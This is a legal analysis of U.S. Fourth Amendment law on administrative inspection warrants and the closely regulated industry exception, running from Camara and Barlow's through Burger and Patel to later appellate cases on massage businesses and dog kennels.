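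The government argued that all businesses in interstate commerce fell within the exception for closely regulated industries. White replied that close regulation was the exception and "the Secretary would make it the rule." The government had relied on a 1936 statute that set minimum wages and maximum hours for certain government contractors, but White wrote that this statute had not prepared every American business for detailed federal control of its working conditions. He also rejected the argument that companies consent to inspections by taking part in interstate commerce, since few businesses can avoid it.

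Barlow also kept his rights when he let employees into the work area. Employees may report what they see there, and the government may use their reports. But an inspector without a warrant has no more right to enter than any member of the public.

White limited the decision to OSHA and wrote that whether other laws could allow warrantless inspections would depend on each law's enforcement needs and privacy protections. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Invalidates Warrantless Entry Under OSHA* (1978) doubted that the ruling could be kept so narrow, because its reasoning seemed to apply equally to other laws that allowed such inspections. But three years later, the Court used the closely regulated exception to uphold warrantless inspections of mines.

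### Two ways to justify the warrant

Under *Barlow's*, one of the two ways an agency can justify an administrative warrant is with specific evidence of an existing violation. The Court's example was the part of the OSHA statute that lets employees report a suspected hazard in writing and request an inspection. The Court said the agency does not need probable cause "in the criminal law sense," but did not say how strong the evidence must be.

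The other way is for the agency to show that it chose this business under a general enforcement plan based on neutral information. The Court suggested using how employees are spread across types of industry in an area, and how often the agency wants to inspect each part of that area. A neutral plan can also take risk into account. The government told the Court that OSHA selected workplaces using each industry's accident record and the number of workers exposed, so more dangerous industries could get more visits.

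Suppose an agency oversees 2,000 factories, 400 of them in industries with high injury rates. It decides to inspect those 400 every two years and the other 1,600 every eight years. To get a warrant for one factory, the agency would show a judge the plan, the factory's industry and the date of its last inspection. The judge would check that the plan's criteria are reasonable and that the factory is due for an inspection. An inspector with a grudge against an owner could not use the plan to get back into a factory that was inspected last year.

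An agency must do more than say that it has a plan. The government's application in Idaho stated that the inspection was part of a program to ensure compliance with the law, but it did not describe the program or give any facts showing why Barlow's came under it. The Supreme Court pointed out this gap in a footnote. It did not decide whether the Idaho court's order was equivalent to a warrant, because the government had chosen not to rely on the order.

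The warrant must also tell the owner what the inspectors may look at and what they are looking for. The Court thought this particularly important for documents. OSHA's rules let inspectors review any records directly related to the purpose of an inspection, including records they had not named at the start. The Court rejected the government's view that inspectors could examine documents this broadly without a warrant.

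### Keeping the element of surprise

The government worried that a warrant requirement would give employers time to hide violations. An employer can quickly put a missing guard back on a machine or clear a blocked exit before the inspector comes back with a warrant, but a badly built wall will still be there.

White's main answer was that an inspector who was turned away could get a warrant *ex parte* and come back unannounced. In an *ex parte* proceeding, the judge hears only the government's side and the owner gets no notice. OSHA's own rules also weakened the government's argument. They required an inspector who was refused entry to report it to his superiors, who would then go to court if necessary. The procedure used in Idaho even gave the company notice of the court case. If such delays had seriously harmed enforcement, White reasoned, OSHA need not have adopted these rules.

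But a warrant obtained after a refusal does not fully restore surprise. The owner knows that an inspector has been there, though not when the inspector will return, and may use the time to fix or hide something. Getting the warrant before the first visit would solve this problem. In its 1972 manual, OSHA told its staff to do so when they expected a refusal, but it dropped the instruction from a later edition.

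The Court has not set a fixed rule on when inspectors may get a warrant before asking for consent. In *Camara*, it expected them normally to ask first, unless there had been a complaint or they had another good reason to enter at once. In *See*, it noted that surprise may be crucial in business inspections, and that whether an advance warrant is reasonable depends on the type of regulation. An agency therefore has a better case for an advance warrant if it can explain what the owner could hide and how quickly.

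### Is the warrant a formality?

Justice Tom Clark, joined by two others, wrote one dissent for both of the 1967 cases. He predicted that cities would print "boxcar warrants," identical except for the street number, "in pads of a thousand or more," and that magistrates would sign them as a matter of course. He thought this would bring the courts into disrepute without protecting anyone. He thought occupants might even be worse off, because the existing rules required inspectors to come at reasonable times, while he believed a warrant would let them enter whenever they chose.

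Clark also doubted that most people would consent once they had a right to refuse. In San Francisco, where the law required people to admit inspectors, fewer than ten had refused in a year. In Portland, Oregon, where inspections were voluntary, occupants refused 2,540 of 16,171 visits in 1966, or about one in six. These figures suggest that refusals could rise sharply, although they come from different cities and the Portland figure covers homes. In *Barlow's*, the majority still expected most businesses to consent, because the government had not shown a widespread pattern of refusals, but it admitted that its ruling might affect how many refused.

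Justice John Paul Stevens dissented in *Barlow's*, joined by Justices Harry Blackmun and William Rehnquist. He argued first from the text of the Fourth Amendment, which says that no warrant shall issue without probable cause. A routine inspection is by definition not based on a reason to suspect the particular business. In his view, the majority had weakened the probable cause requirement so that it could require warrants where they did not belong. The framers had feared overly broad warrants above all. Stevens would have asked only whether the inspections were reasonable, and would have given more weight to Congress's judgment that OSHA needed to make them without a warrant.

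Stevens also argued that the warrant was "essentially a formality." A warrant is supposed to show the owner that the law allows the inspection, that the inspector is following the agency's program, and what the inspection's limits are. But OSHA inspectors already carried photo identification, an employer could call a toll-free number to check their authority, and the statute itself set out what they could inspect. If a company refused entry, an inspector who wanted to harass it would have to explain the refusal to his superiors and get a court order before he could force his way in. Under the majority's approach, Stevens wrote, a magistrate would decide only whether an inspection departed from senior officials' schedule, so an employer whom nobody suspected of anything would have no protection against the inspection itself.

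White replied that without warrants, officials, especially those in the field, would have "almost unbridled discretion" over when and whom to search. With a warrant, someone outside the agency confirms that the inspection is reasonable, that a statute authorizes it and that it follows a plan with "specific neutral criteria." The owner also learns the limits of the search when it takes place.

Stevens is right that a neutral plan does not help a company that does not want to be inspected. But the plan makes it harder for an agency to single out a company for a bad reason, because the agency must tell a judge which rule selected that company. The strength of this protection depends on whether judges check the agency's explanation. The Idaho court had issued its order without a description of OSHA's program, the kind of rubber-stamping Clark had predicted. But that omission also shows why White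 wanted agencies to explain their plans to a judge.

### Blackie's: warrants to look for people

In *Camara*, *See* and *Barlow's*, inspectors wanted to examine buildings and working conditions. Immigration officers tried to use the same kind of warrant to find people. In March 1978 they searched a restaurant in Washington, D.C., and arrested 15 people during the supper hour, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Blackie's House of Beef, Inc. v. Castillo* (1978). They returned in November with a new warrant to find, question and remove 14 employees they believed were deportable, according to the same court's second *Blackie's House of Beef, Inc. v. Castillo* (1979).

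The trial judge ruled against the government in both cases. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit heard them together in 1981. It agreed with the trial judge about the first warrant but upheld the second, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Blackie's House of Beef v. Castillo* recounts. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

The appeals court recognized that an immigration raid differed from a workplace safety inspection, but thought it also differed from a criminal investigation, partly because employers then faced no penalty for knowingly hiring people who were in the country illegally. According to Inside Privacy, the court therefore did not require the probable cause needed for a criminal search. The warrant only had to be specific and reliable enough to keep officers from acting with unbridled discretion. The government met this lower standard with information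 that undocumented immigrants worked at the restaurant. The Ninth Circuit followed *Blackie's* in 1986.

Immigration lawyers also use the term "administrative warrant" for an arrest order that an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officer signs without a judge's approval. As Buchanan explains in *Understanding ICE Warrants*, this order alone does not allow officers to enter the non-public parts of a workplace without the employer's consent. A *Blackie's* warrant, which a judge issues, does allow them to enter.

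### The Texas refusal

In May 2025, the government asked the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas for a *Blackie's* warrant. ICE wanted to search a business, including any locked rooms, for people who might be in the country unlawfully, and to investigate whether the business had a pattern of employing them. Magistrate Judge Andrew Edison refused to issue the warrant (*In re Sealed Search Warrant Application*, 2025).

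Edison found no law that authorized an administrative warrant of this kind. The immigration statute lets officers question people and, in some circumstances, arrest them without a warrant, but it does not expressly provide for warrants to search businesses. The D.C. Circuit had inferred authority for such warrants from the officers' enforcement duties. Edison concluded that later Supreme Court decisions had ruled this out, because courts cannot rely on a general power to issue orders when a specific rule covers the subject. The specific rule here was Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which covers warrants "to search for and seize a person" and requires probable cause. OSHA's statute, by contrast, expressly gave inspectors the power to enter and inspect workplaces, so a warrant would only put that power into effect.

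He also rejected the lesser showing that *Blackie's* had allowed. The *Blackie's* court had relied on the absence of penalties for employers who knowingly hire unauthorized workers, but Congress created civil and criminal penalties in November 1986. Edison called the new search "inherently criminal" because the owner could face prosecution. He wrote that it "simply cannot be right" to allow it on less evidence than a criminal search requires.

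Finally, Edison found the warrant too broad. The government had identified particular employees whose identity documents did not match them, and it may have had enough evidence for criminal warrants against several. But it asked to search anywhere in the business for anyone who might be in the country unlawfully. Edison compared this to the general warrants of colonial times.

Edison's argument about criminal penalties goes too far if it means that any possible penalty for the owner makes an inspection criminal. San Francisco enforced its housing code with criminal penalties, and the Supreme Court in *Camara* still allowed inspection warrants on a lesser showing than a criminal search requires. His other grounds are stronger. ICE had no express power to inspect, was investigating a possible crime and wanted to seize people. An inspection of an AI data center would usually target machines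 and records, so a court could distinguish it from the Texas raid if a statute clearly authorized the inspection.

The government filed a nearly identical application with another judge, who sent it back to Edison. Edison refused it in June 2025 and criticized the government for shopping around for a friendlier judge, Buchanan reports. He noted that the district court could not review his first decision, but that the government could apply again. His rulings do not bind other courts and conflict with the older decisions of the D.C. and Ninth Circuits. When the government later sought a warrant to search a factory in the Northern District of New York, it again relied on those two circuit decisions and told the court about the Texas refusal, according to an opinion published by FindLaw.

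## When may inspectors enter a business with no warrant at all?

In the four closely regulated industries, inspectors do not always need a warrant, even when the owner objects. The Supreme Court added these industries one at a time between 1970 and 1987. Its explanation of why their owners can expect less privacy changed from case to case, and each change made it easier for another industry to qualify.

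### Liquor: a long history of inspection

A federal tax agent who was a guest at a party in a New York catering business noticed a possible violation of the liquor tax law. Agents returned during another party, inspected the cellar without the manager's consent, and asked him to open a locked liquor storeroom. He said that only Rozzo, the company's president, could open it. Rozzo arrived, refused, and asked whether the agents had a warrant. They said they did not need one. When he kept refusing, an agent broke the lock, and the agents took bottles they apparently suspected had been illegally refilled.

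In *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970), the government defended a warrantless search by pointing to history. A 1660 English law let commissioners enter brewing houses on demand, and Massachusetts had a similar law in 1692. In 1791, the year the states ratified the Fourth Amendment, Congress taxed spirits and let officers inspect distilleries and importers' premises without a warrant. This history suggests that the people who adopted the Amendment did not think such inspections unreasonable. Justice William O. Douglas, writing for the majority, agreed that Congress had broad power over liquor inspections and that the warrant rule from *See* did not apply to them.

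The caterer still won. The statutes let agents enter a liquor dealer's premises during business hours and set a $500 fine for refusing, but they did not mention forced entry. Douglas concluded that Congress had chosen the fine instead of force. Chief Justice Warren Burger, one of three dissenters, thought this let dealers avoid inspection too easily. At the time $500 bought four or five cases of spirits, so a dealer with a large illegal stock would rather pay than let agents in. Douglas's reasoning suggests that Congress could have authorized forced entry if it had said so clearly.

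### Guns: an urgent need and a dealer's choice

Two years later the Court extended the exception to a trade with a much shorter history of federal control. A Treasury agent and a city policeman visited a pawnshop whose operator had a federal license to sell sporting weapons. The agent inspected the books and asked to enter a locked gun storeroom. He had no warrant, and when the operator asked about one, the agent handed over a copy of the section of the Gun Control Act of 1968 that authorized inspections. The operator replied, "Well, that's what it says so I guess it's okay," and unlocked the room. The agent found two sawed-off rifles that the license did not cover, and a court convicted the operator of dealing in such weapons without paying a special tax.

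The Supreme Court upheld the search in *United States v. Biswell* (1972), with only Douglas dissenting. Justice Byron White, again writing for the majority, admitted that gun regulation was "not as deeply rooted in history" as liquor regulation. He relied instead on the government's urgent interest in preventing violent crime. Inspections helped officials trace weapons and stop sales to people who should not have them.

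White also explained why a gun shop differed from the warehouse in *See*. An owner cannot easily hide or quickly correct a violation of the building code, so inspectors lose little by getting a warrant first. But inspectors have to visit a gun dealer unannounced, and perhaps often, to check the stock effectively. He thought a warrant flexible enough to allow such visits would hardly protect the dealer.

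Finally, the dealer had chosen this business and accepted a federal license, knowing that officials would inspect his records and guns. Every year the government sent each licensee an updated collection of the rules. White wrote that in an inspection system "carefully limited in time, place, and scope," a valid statute makes the search lawful whether or not the owner agrees, so he did not treat the dealer's remark at the storeroom door as the legal basis for the search.

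Douglas objected that the gun law's inspection clause was almost identical to the liquor law's. He considered any search over the owner's objection forcible, even if nobody broke a lock, and concluded that Congress had not authorized this one either. Under the majority's approach, an owner who faces a valid inspection law must either let the inspectors in or risk prosecution. The majority treats letting them in much like obeying a warrant.

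### Mines: a detailed statute instead of a long history

In July 1978, a federal inspector visited quarries of the Waukesha Lime and Stone Company in Wisconsin to see whether it had corrected 25 safety and health violations. After about an hour, Douglas Dewey, the company's president, refused to let the inspection continue without a warrant. The inspector issued a citation, and the Secretary of Labor asked a federal court to order the company to admit inspectors. The trial court ruled for the company because federal regulation of stone quarries had begun only in 1966.

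The Supreme Court reversed 8–1 in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981). Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the majority, noted that mining was among the country's most dangerous industries, and that Congress had found hazards in a mine easy to conceal from an inspector who gave advance warning. He relied most on how closely the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 controlled inspectors:

- They had to inspect every surface mine at least twice a year and every underground mine at least four times.
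- They had to inspect mines that produced explosive gases at irregular intervals of 5, 10 or 15 days.
- They had to return to mines where they had found violations, and to come at once if a miner reported a violation or an imminent danger.
- They could enforce only standards that the Act or published regulations set out.

A mine owner could therefore predict that inspectors would come and what they would look for. The workplace safety law in *Barlow's* covered nearly every employer and let officials choose which sites to inspect. Marshall warned that warrantless inspections may be unconstitutional if they are so random or rare that an owner does not really expect them.

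The Act also prohibited forced entry. If an operator refused, the Secretary had to sue for a court order, and the operator could then argue that the inspection went beyond the law or ask the judge to protect special privacy interests. In an earlier mine case, a court had ordered inspectors to keep trade secrets confidential. An operator could still be fined for refusing. An administrative law judge had upheld a $1,000 penalty against Waukesha, and that penalty was under review when the Supreme Court ruled.

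Marshall then rejected the argument that only an industry with a long history of regulation could qualify. How long the rules had existed would often be important, he wrote, but their "pervasiveness and regularity" ultimately decided the question. If a long history were required, he reasoned, inspectors could never enter a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power without a warrant, however carefully Congress wrote the law. The Court did not need the nuclear power example to decide a case about quarries, but it shows that the majority did not mean to exclude young industries.

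Justice Potter Stewart dissented. He pointed out that the Court in *Barlow's* had distinguished these businesses by their long tradition of close supervision. Someone who enters such a trade knows about the tradition and so in effect consents to inspections, but a quarry owner who started before 1966 had given no such consent. Stewart warned that Congress could now label any industry dangerous, regulate it heavily, and take away its owners' protection "by legislative fiat."

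If the exception depends on consent, the majority had no good answer to this. But Marshall had largely replaced consent with notice. On his reasoning, an owner who "cannot help but be aware" of future inspections has a weaker claim to privacy, even if the owner never agreed to them.

Justice William Rehnquist voted for the government but did not accept this reasoning. He observed that Congress had regulated illegal drugs for longer than it had regulated mines, yet the Court would strike down a law that let officers search without a warrant wherever they reasonably suspected drug activity. He agreed with the result only because people could see most of the quarry without entering the property.

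### Joseph Burger's junkyard

Joseph Burger took cars apart and sold the parts in Brooklyn, on an open lot behind a high metal fence. At about noon on November 17, 1982, five plainclothes officers from the Auto Crimes Division of the New York City police entered the lot. The division inspected five to ten such businesses a day, apparently from a list that detectives had compiled. The trial record did not show why the officers chose Burger's yard that day.

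The officers asked Burger for his license and his "police book," the record of vehicles and parts that state law required him to keep. He said he had neither. The officers said they would inspect the yard under the state's vehicle dismantling law, and he did not object. They copied the identification numbers from several vehicles and parts, checked them against a police computer, and found that some were stolen. They also found a wheelchair and a walker from a stolen vehicle. Prosecutors charged Burger with five counts of possessing stolen property and one of dismantling vehicles without registration.

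Burger asked the courts to exclude the evidence. Two New York courts refused, but the state's highest court ruled for him. It found that the law simply gave police a convenient way to enforce criminal penalties for possessing stolen goods. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed 6–3 in *New York v. Burger* (1987).

Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the majority, first explained why vehicle dismantling was closely regulated. A dismantler had to register with the state, pay a fee and list certain past convictions and arrests. He had to keep the police book and display his registration number at his premises, on his business papers and on the vehicles and parts he handled. Working without registration was a felony, and breaking the other rules could lead to criminal penalties, fines or the loss of his license. Many other states had similar laws.

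New York had passed this law only in 1973 and added the inspection clause in 1979. Blackmun answered that car junkyards were a new branch of the old junk and secondhand trade. Brooklyn and New York City had required junk shops to keep records and accept warrantless inspections for at least 140 years. Under this approach, an industry's history of regulation depends partly on how broadly a court defines it.

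The opinion is weaker authority than its length suggests on whether the trade was closely regulated, because hardly anyone had contested that. New York's highest court had not denied it, and Burger himself seemed to concede it.

### The Burger test

Blackmun held that even in a closely regulated industry, a warrantless inspection is reasonable only if it meets three conditions. Together they make up the Burger test:

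1. The government must have a substantial interest behind the regulatory scheme.
2. Warrantless inspections must be necessary to further that scheme.
3. The inspection law must be certain and regular enough in its application to substitute for a warrant.

New York easily showed a substantial interest. Its governor had reported more than 130,000 car thefts in 1976, with losses above $225 million. Blackmun added that junkyards were the main market for stolen cars and parts, so the state could rationally expect to reduce theft by regulating them. Justice William Brennan, in dissent, would have required an "urgent" interest, the word White had used in the gun case.

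Blackmun argued that inspections without a warrant were necessary because stolen cars and parts often pass quickly through a junkyard, so officers need to make frequent, unannounced visits to catch them. Brennan replied, as White had in *Barlow's*, that officers who need surprise can get a warrant *ex parte*. That works well for an agency that plans a few visits a year, but less well when the goods may be gone in a day. Still, Brennan thought a state that wanted frequent inspections should at least tell the industry so.

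Under the remaining condition, the statute must do the two jobs of a warrant. The owner must be able to learn from it that the law permits the search and how far the search may go, and it must limit the inspectors' discretion. Blackmun found that New York's law did both. Dismantlers could learn from it who could inspect them and what they had to produce. Officers could inspect only dismantlers and related businesses, only during regular business hours, and could examine only the required records and the vehicles and parts those records covered.

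New York's law set no limit on the number of visits. Blackmun treated this as one factor among several and noted that the Court had upheld the gun law without such a limit. The statutes in the four cases controlled inspectors to very different degrees:

| Trade | When and how often inspectors could come | What they could examine | If the owner refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquor | Business hours; no set number of visits | Required records and stored liquor | $500 forfeit |
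| Guns | Business hours; no set number of visits | Required records, guns and ammunition | Criminal offense |
| Mines | At least two visits a year for surface mines and four for underground mines | Compliance with published safety and health standards | Suit for a court order; civil penalty |
| Junkyards | Business hours; no set number of visits | Required records, and the vehicles and parts they covered | Misdemeanor |

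A legislature that copied the mining law would be on much safer ground than one that copied New York's.

### Brennan's objections

Brennan accepted the exception for closely regulated businesses but thought the majority had applied it too broadly. Marshall, who had written the mining decision, joined all of Brennan's dissent, and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor joined most of it.

Brennan argued first that New York barely regulated vehicle dismantlers. They had to register, pay a fee, display a number and keep a book. No rule covered the condition of the yard, the equipment, the working methods or the hours. New York City had similar and often stricter rules for bowling alleys, laundries, locksmiths, sidewalk cafes and coffeehouses. If the dismantlers' rules were enough to make a trade closely regulated, he wrote, few businesses would fall outside the category. He also refused to count the inspections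 as evidence of close regulation, because the state would then be using its inspection power to justify that power.

Brennan next argued that the statute could not replace a warrant even if the trade was closely regulated. It did not guarantee regular inspections, set a minimum or maximum number, or give officers any rule for choosing a junkyard. The state could not explain why officers had picked Burger's. Brennan was right about the text. The inspection clause required a dismantler to admit any police officer who asked during business hours, but it set no schedule. It therefore did not support Blackmun's claim that operators would know from the statute to expect inspections "on a regular basis."

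### Inspections that also uncover crime

Brennan's last objection, which O'Connor did not join, was that the officers had really conducted a criminal search. Before they looked at any cars, Burger had admitted that he had no registration and no police book. That meant he had already violated every requirement of the regulatory scheme, which did not separately forbid him to possess stolen cars, so the officers could find only evidence of crime. Brennan saw the wheelchair and walker as confirmation, since they were neither vehicles nor vehicle parts.

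Brennan said the officers should have stopped and applied for a criminal search warrant. Some could have stayed to make sure Burger did no more business while others went to a judge. The situation would have been different if Burger had been registered, because the state could then have revoked his registration for possessing stolen vehicles, and checking the cars would have had a regulatory purpose.

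Blackmun answered that a state may address one social problem with both regulation and criminal law. Criminal law punishes particular acts, while regulation tells a business how to operate and lets officials check that it does. New York wanted to keep car thieves out of the dismantling business and to trace vehicles, and checking the stock served both goals even when the owner had no records. He pointed out that if missing records prevented a full inspection, an owner could avoid one by not keeping a police book, while an honest competitor who kept one would have his yard inspected.

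That is a persuasive point about fairness between businesses, but it does not fully answer Brennan. The police could also have inspected Burger's stock with a warrant, and his admissions had given them a reason to ask for one.

Blackmun held that finding evidence of other crimes during a proper inspection does not make the inspection illegal. He also saw no constitutional problem in using police officers as inspectors, since many states cannot afford a specialized agency for each set of rules. He did not decide whether the officers could lawfully examine and seize the wheelchair and walker, because New York's highest court had not addressed that question.

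### Searches only for evidence of crime

The government still cannot use the exception simply to gather evidence for a prosecution. In the mining case, the Court noted that officials ordinarily need a criminal warrant to search commercial property for contraband or evidence of crime, unless there is consent or an emergency. The majority in *Burger* did not dispute this. It found that the New York legislature had real regulatory purposes and had not used the scheme as a pretext. It also found no reason to think this inspection was a pretext, because nobody contested that the officers had acted solely under the inspection law.

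Different facts could therefore lead to a different result. In *People v. Pace* (1984), officers searched a New York salvage yard without a warrant right after they began to suspect criminal activity there, and a state appeals court refused to apply the exception for administrative inspections. Officers may also lose their authority partway through a visit. Brennan compared Burger's case to the fire cases, in which investigators who have found a fire's cause need a criminal warrant to search further.

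Brennan left open the harder question of whether a legislature could make conduct that is already a crime a regulatory violation as well, and then authorize inspections to look for it. He thought legislatures would be tempted to do this as regulation and criminal law increasingly overlapped.

A business may also struggle to keep evidence from an unlawful inspection out of court. In *Illinois v. Krull* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use evidence that police had found while reasonably relying on an inspection statute, even though a court later held the statute unconstitutional. *Junking Fourth Amendment*, a legal comment on *Krull* and the Brooklyn junkyard case, argues that the two decisions expanded the exception and reduced Fourth Amendment protection. A company that doubts an inspection law is constitutional therefore has good reason to challenge it before inspectors arrive.

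States can protect businesses more than the federal Constitution does. In *People v. Keta*, decided together with *People v. Scott* (1992), New York's highest court voted 4–3 to reject the U.S. Supreme Court's junkyard ruling under the state constitution. That decision restricts New York's own officials but not federal inspectors.

### Two separate questions

Whether an industry is closely regulated is a separate question in these cases from whether a particular inspection law is reasonable. Lawyers often confuse the two, understandably, because Blackmun used the same passage from the mining case for both. He asked whether regulation is so comprehensive and defined that an owner cannot help but expect inspections, and he used the answer to decide both whether dismantling was closely regulated and whether the statute gave owners the notice that a warrant would.

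A court looks at how the government controls an industry as a whole, including licenses, operating rules, penalties and history, to decide whether the industry is closely regulated. It uses the Burger test to decide whether an inspection law is reasonable, based on why officials need to enter without a warrant and what limits the law puts on them.

The government has to win on both questions. The liquor trade in *Colonnade* was closely regulated, but the agents still acted unlawfully because Congress had not authorized them to break the lock. If Congress replaced the mining law with one that let any official enter any mine at any hour for any reason, the new law would almost certainly fail the Burger test, even though mining would still be closely regulated. Even under a carefully limited inspection law for furniture shops, inspectors would need a warrant if the owner objected, unless that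 trade was closely regulated. In *Patel*, the Court found that the city's inspection law would have failed even if hotels had been closely regulated.

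## How far does the exception reach after the Patel decision of 2015?

The Supreme Court has not recognized a new closely regulated industry since junkyards in 1987. Los Angeles asked it to add hotels, and the Court refused 5–4 in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). It also held that a business outside the exception must have a chance to contest an official demand before it is punished for refusing. Lower courts have disagreed about how much the decision narrowed the exception.

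### The hotel register ordinance

Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name, address, vehicle, arrival and departure times, room, rate and method of payment. Guests who paid cash, had no reservation or took a room for less than 12 hours also had to show photo identification. Hotels had to keep these records for 90 days at or next to the reception desk and show them to any city police officer who asked. Officers were supposed to avoid disrupting the business where possible, but they needed no reason to visit and could come as often as they liked. Refusing to show the records was a misdemeanor that carried up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine.

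Motel operators and a lodging association sued in 2003. They accepted the duty to keep a register and objected only to showing it on demand. They brought a facial challenge, which attacks a law itself rather than one use of it.

The city argued that no such challenge could succeed because some inspections would always be lawful, such as those with a warrant, with the owner's consent or in an emergency. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the majority, replied that officers in those situations do not need the ordinance to search, so a court should consider only the searches that the law authorizes. A business can therefore challenge an inspection law without proving that any one inspection was abusive.

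Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, dissented on this point. He gave five examples of uses of the ordinance that he considered lawful. In one, a motel owner agrees to an inspection, but an employee who has been pocketing room charges hides the register. Alito thought the city could punish that employee, and that the Court should therefore have barred only the unconstitutional uses of the provision.

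### A chance to object before punishment

Sotomayor assumed that the inspections were administrative searches meant to make hotels keep proper records. She then applied a rule from *See*, the 1967 warehouse case. Unless there is consent, an emergency or a similar exception, the target of an administrative search must have an opportunity for precompliance review, meaning review by a neutral decision maker before any penalty for refusing. Los Angeles offered no such review. Police could arrest an operator on the spot for refusing a search, even if they had already searched the hotel "10 times a day, every day, for three months" and found nothing.

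The Court did not require any particular procedure, but it described one that the motels had accepted:

1. An officer fills out an administrative subpoena, usually a simple form, without needing probable cause.
2. The operator hands over the register, as the Court expected most to do, or asks a neutral decision maker to cancel the subpoena.
3. The decision maker, who can be an administrative law judge within the government, rules on the objection before any search takes place.

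An officer who reasonably suspects that the operator will alter the register may guard it until the hearing. Police can also get an administrative warrant without telling the hotel. Sotomayor cited a 2002 Justice Department count of about 335 federal administrative subpoena powers as evidence that agencies can work under such procedures.

Justice Antonin Scalia, whose dissent Thomas and Chief Justice John Roberts joined, called guarding the register "equal parts 1984 and Alice in Wonderland." He objected that it would protect a motel from a brief look at its register by letting police seize the register or stand in the lobby for hours. He was right that guarding a register can be more intrusive than reading it. But police would need to guard one only when an operator objected and they suspected tampering, which the majority expected to be very rare.

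The ordinance in *Patel* did not let police enter the non-public areas of a hotel, so the subpoena procedure is a model only for demands for records. The warrant rule from *See* and *Barlow's* still governs entry to non-public areas.

### Why hotels did not qualify

The city's main defense was that hotels are closely regulated. Sotomayor replied that the Court had recognized only four such industries in 45 years, and that simply listing them showed that hotels did not belong. She considered those four dangerous in a way hotels were not, since "nothing inherent in the operation of hotels poses a clear and significant risk" to public welfare. Criminals can misuse a hotel, as they can almost any business premises, but that does not make hotels "intrinsically dangerous."

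She also found the rules for hotels too ordinary to bring them under the exception. Hotels had to have a license, collect taxes, post their rates and change the linen between guests, but every business in Los Angeles needed a license. If such rules were enough, she wrote, it would be hard to imagine a business that did not qualify. She cited a brief from Google, which had supported the motels, for this point.

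The city also relied on history, citing old laws such as a 1786 Massachusetts act that required innkeepers to provide lodging for travelers and hay for their horses. Sotomayor answered that a duty to take in guests is different from a duty to accept warrantless searches. She noted approvingly that the city had not tried to use the register ordinance itself as proof of close regulation.

The ordinance would also have failed the Burger test, because officers could keep an inspection a surprise by getting an *ex parte* warrant, and nothing in the ordinance limited which hotels they inspected or how often.

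### Scalia's case for a broader exception

Scalia argued that the exception had always depended on what people expect when they enter a trade, not on danger. Caterers who serve alcohol are hardly dangerous either. This is a fair criticism of the majority's list, since a junkyard helps thieves sell stolen cars much as a motel can give traffickers a place to hide. The majority's best reply is that junkyards were the main outlet for stolen cars, while hotels are one of many places where people commit crimes.

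In Scalia's view, hotels met every traditional criterion. In 1788 Massachusetts still let local officers called tithingmen search public houses every Sunday without a warrant. Sotomayor's opinion does not discuss this evidence of actual searches. Los Angeles hotels also had to follow more rules than New York junkyards, and cities or counties in at least 41 states had similar register laws.

Justice Scalia, dissenting in *Patel*, thought it meant little that the Supreme Court had recognized only four closely regulated industries, since the Court chooses which cases to hear. Before *Patel* it had refused to apply that label only once, in *Barlow's*. Lower courts, which cannot choose their cases, had applied it to pharmacies, nursing homes, day-care facilities, jewelers, barbershops and rabbit dealers.

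Scalia also argued that inspections had to be a surprise. He said police could not know in advance which of the city's more than 2,000 motels would refuse them, and a motel that refused could fill in false entries while officers went to a judge. Police would therefore need a warrant before every visit. The majority answered that the city had no evidence that hotels would often refuse. Scalia replied that officials could also have gotten *ex parte* warrants for liquor dealers, gun shops, mines and junkyards, but the Court had upheld warrantless inspection of all four. In his view, the majority had implicitly overruled those cases.

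Readers disagreed from the start about how much the decision had changed. City Attorney Mike Feuer called it a "narrow ruling" and expected to write a new ordinance that complied with it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High court strikes down L.A. law on motel, hotel registry inspections* (2015). In *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*, published on the day of the decision, Little thought the Court appeared to be restricting the earlier doctrine on closely regulated industries.

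### Massage businesses in California

The Ninth Circuit took the narrower view of *Patel* in 2021. Phillip Killgore ran the Lavender Massage Center in South El Monte, California, under a city permit with 16 conditions, including limits on his opening hours and requirements for his employees' qualifications. Under one condition, he "must allow 2 inspections a year." After an undercover officer reported an offer of sex in 2017, police searched the business with a warrant. Killgore said city officials then entered three times in February 2018 without a warrant or his consent and searched non-public areas for permit violations. The city brought no criminal charges but revoked his permit.

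A three-judge panel unanimously ruled for the city. In *Phillip Killgore v. City of South El Monte*, Owens (2021) explained that California had regulated massage for more than 30 years, and that a 2014 state law, a city ordinance and the permit itself now governed the business in detail. Owens wrote that *Patel* concerned "a very different business," since the Supreme Court had repeatedly recognized core Fourth Amendment protections in hotels. That distinction is weak, because the cases he cited protect guests in their rooms, while the motel owners in *Patel* were defending their own business records.

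Owens also did not ask whether massage itself poses a clear and significant risk to the public. He found a substantial government interest in curbing prostitution and human trafficking, but Los Angeles had given much the same reason in Patel for inspecting hotel registers. He accepted that massage businesses could easily hide violations, without asking for evidence that they did. He also read the permit's two inspections a year as a minimum, so the permit did not limit how often the city could visit.

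Killgore argued that he should at least have had precompliance review. Owens replied that this requirement applies to ordinary administrative searches, and that inspections of closely regulated businesses need only pass the Burger test.

### Dog kennels in Kansas

The Tenth Circuit asked for much more evidence in a case about a dog kennel. Scott Johnson boarded and trained other people's bird dogs on the Kansas homestead he shared with his wife, Harlene Hoyt. State law treated his acceptance of a kennel license as consent to inspections, and since 2018 it had barred inspectors from giving notice. He could lose the license if he refused an inspection, and he owed $200 if nobody opened the premises within 30 minutes of an inspector's arrival. A trial judge dismissed the couple's lawsuit in 2023.

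The Tenth Circuit revived their Fourth Amendment claims on June 10, 2024. It rejected their argument that the exception never applies to a home, because a home used as a business can be inspected like one. But as Hartz (2024), in *Johnson v. Smith*, explained, the state had not shown that boarding and training kennels were closely regulated. He drew four criteria from *Patel* and earlier cases:

- the history of warrantless inspections in the industry
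- how extensive and intrusive the regulation is
- whether other jurisdictions have similar schemes
- whether the industry would threaten public welfare if left unregulated

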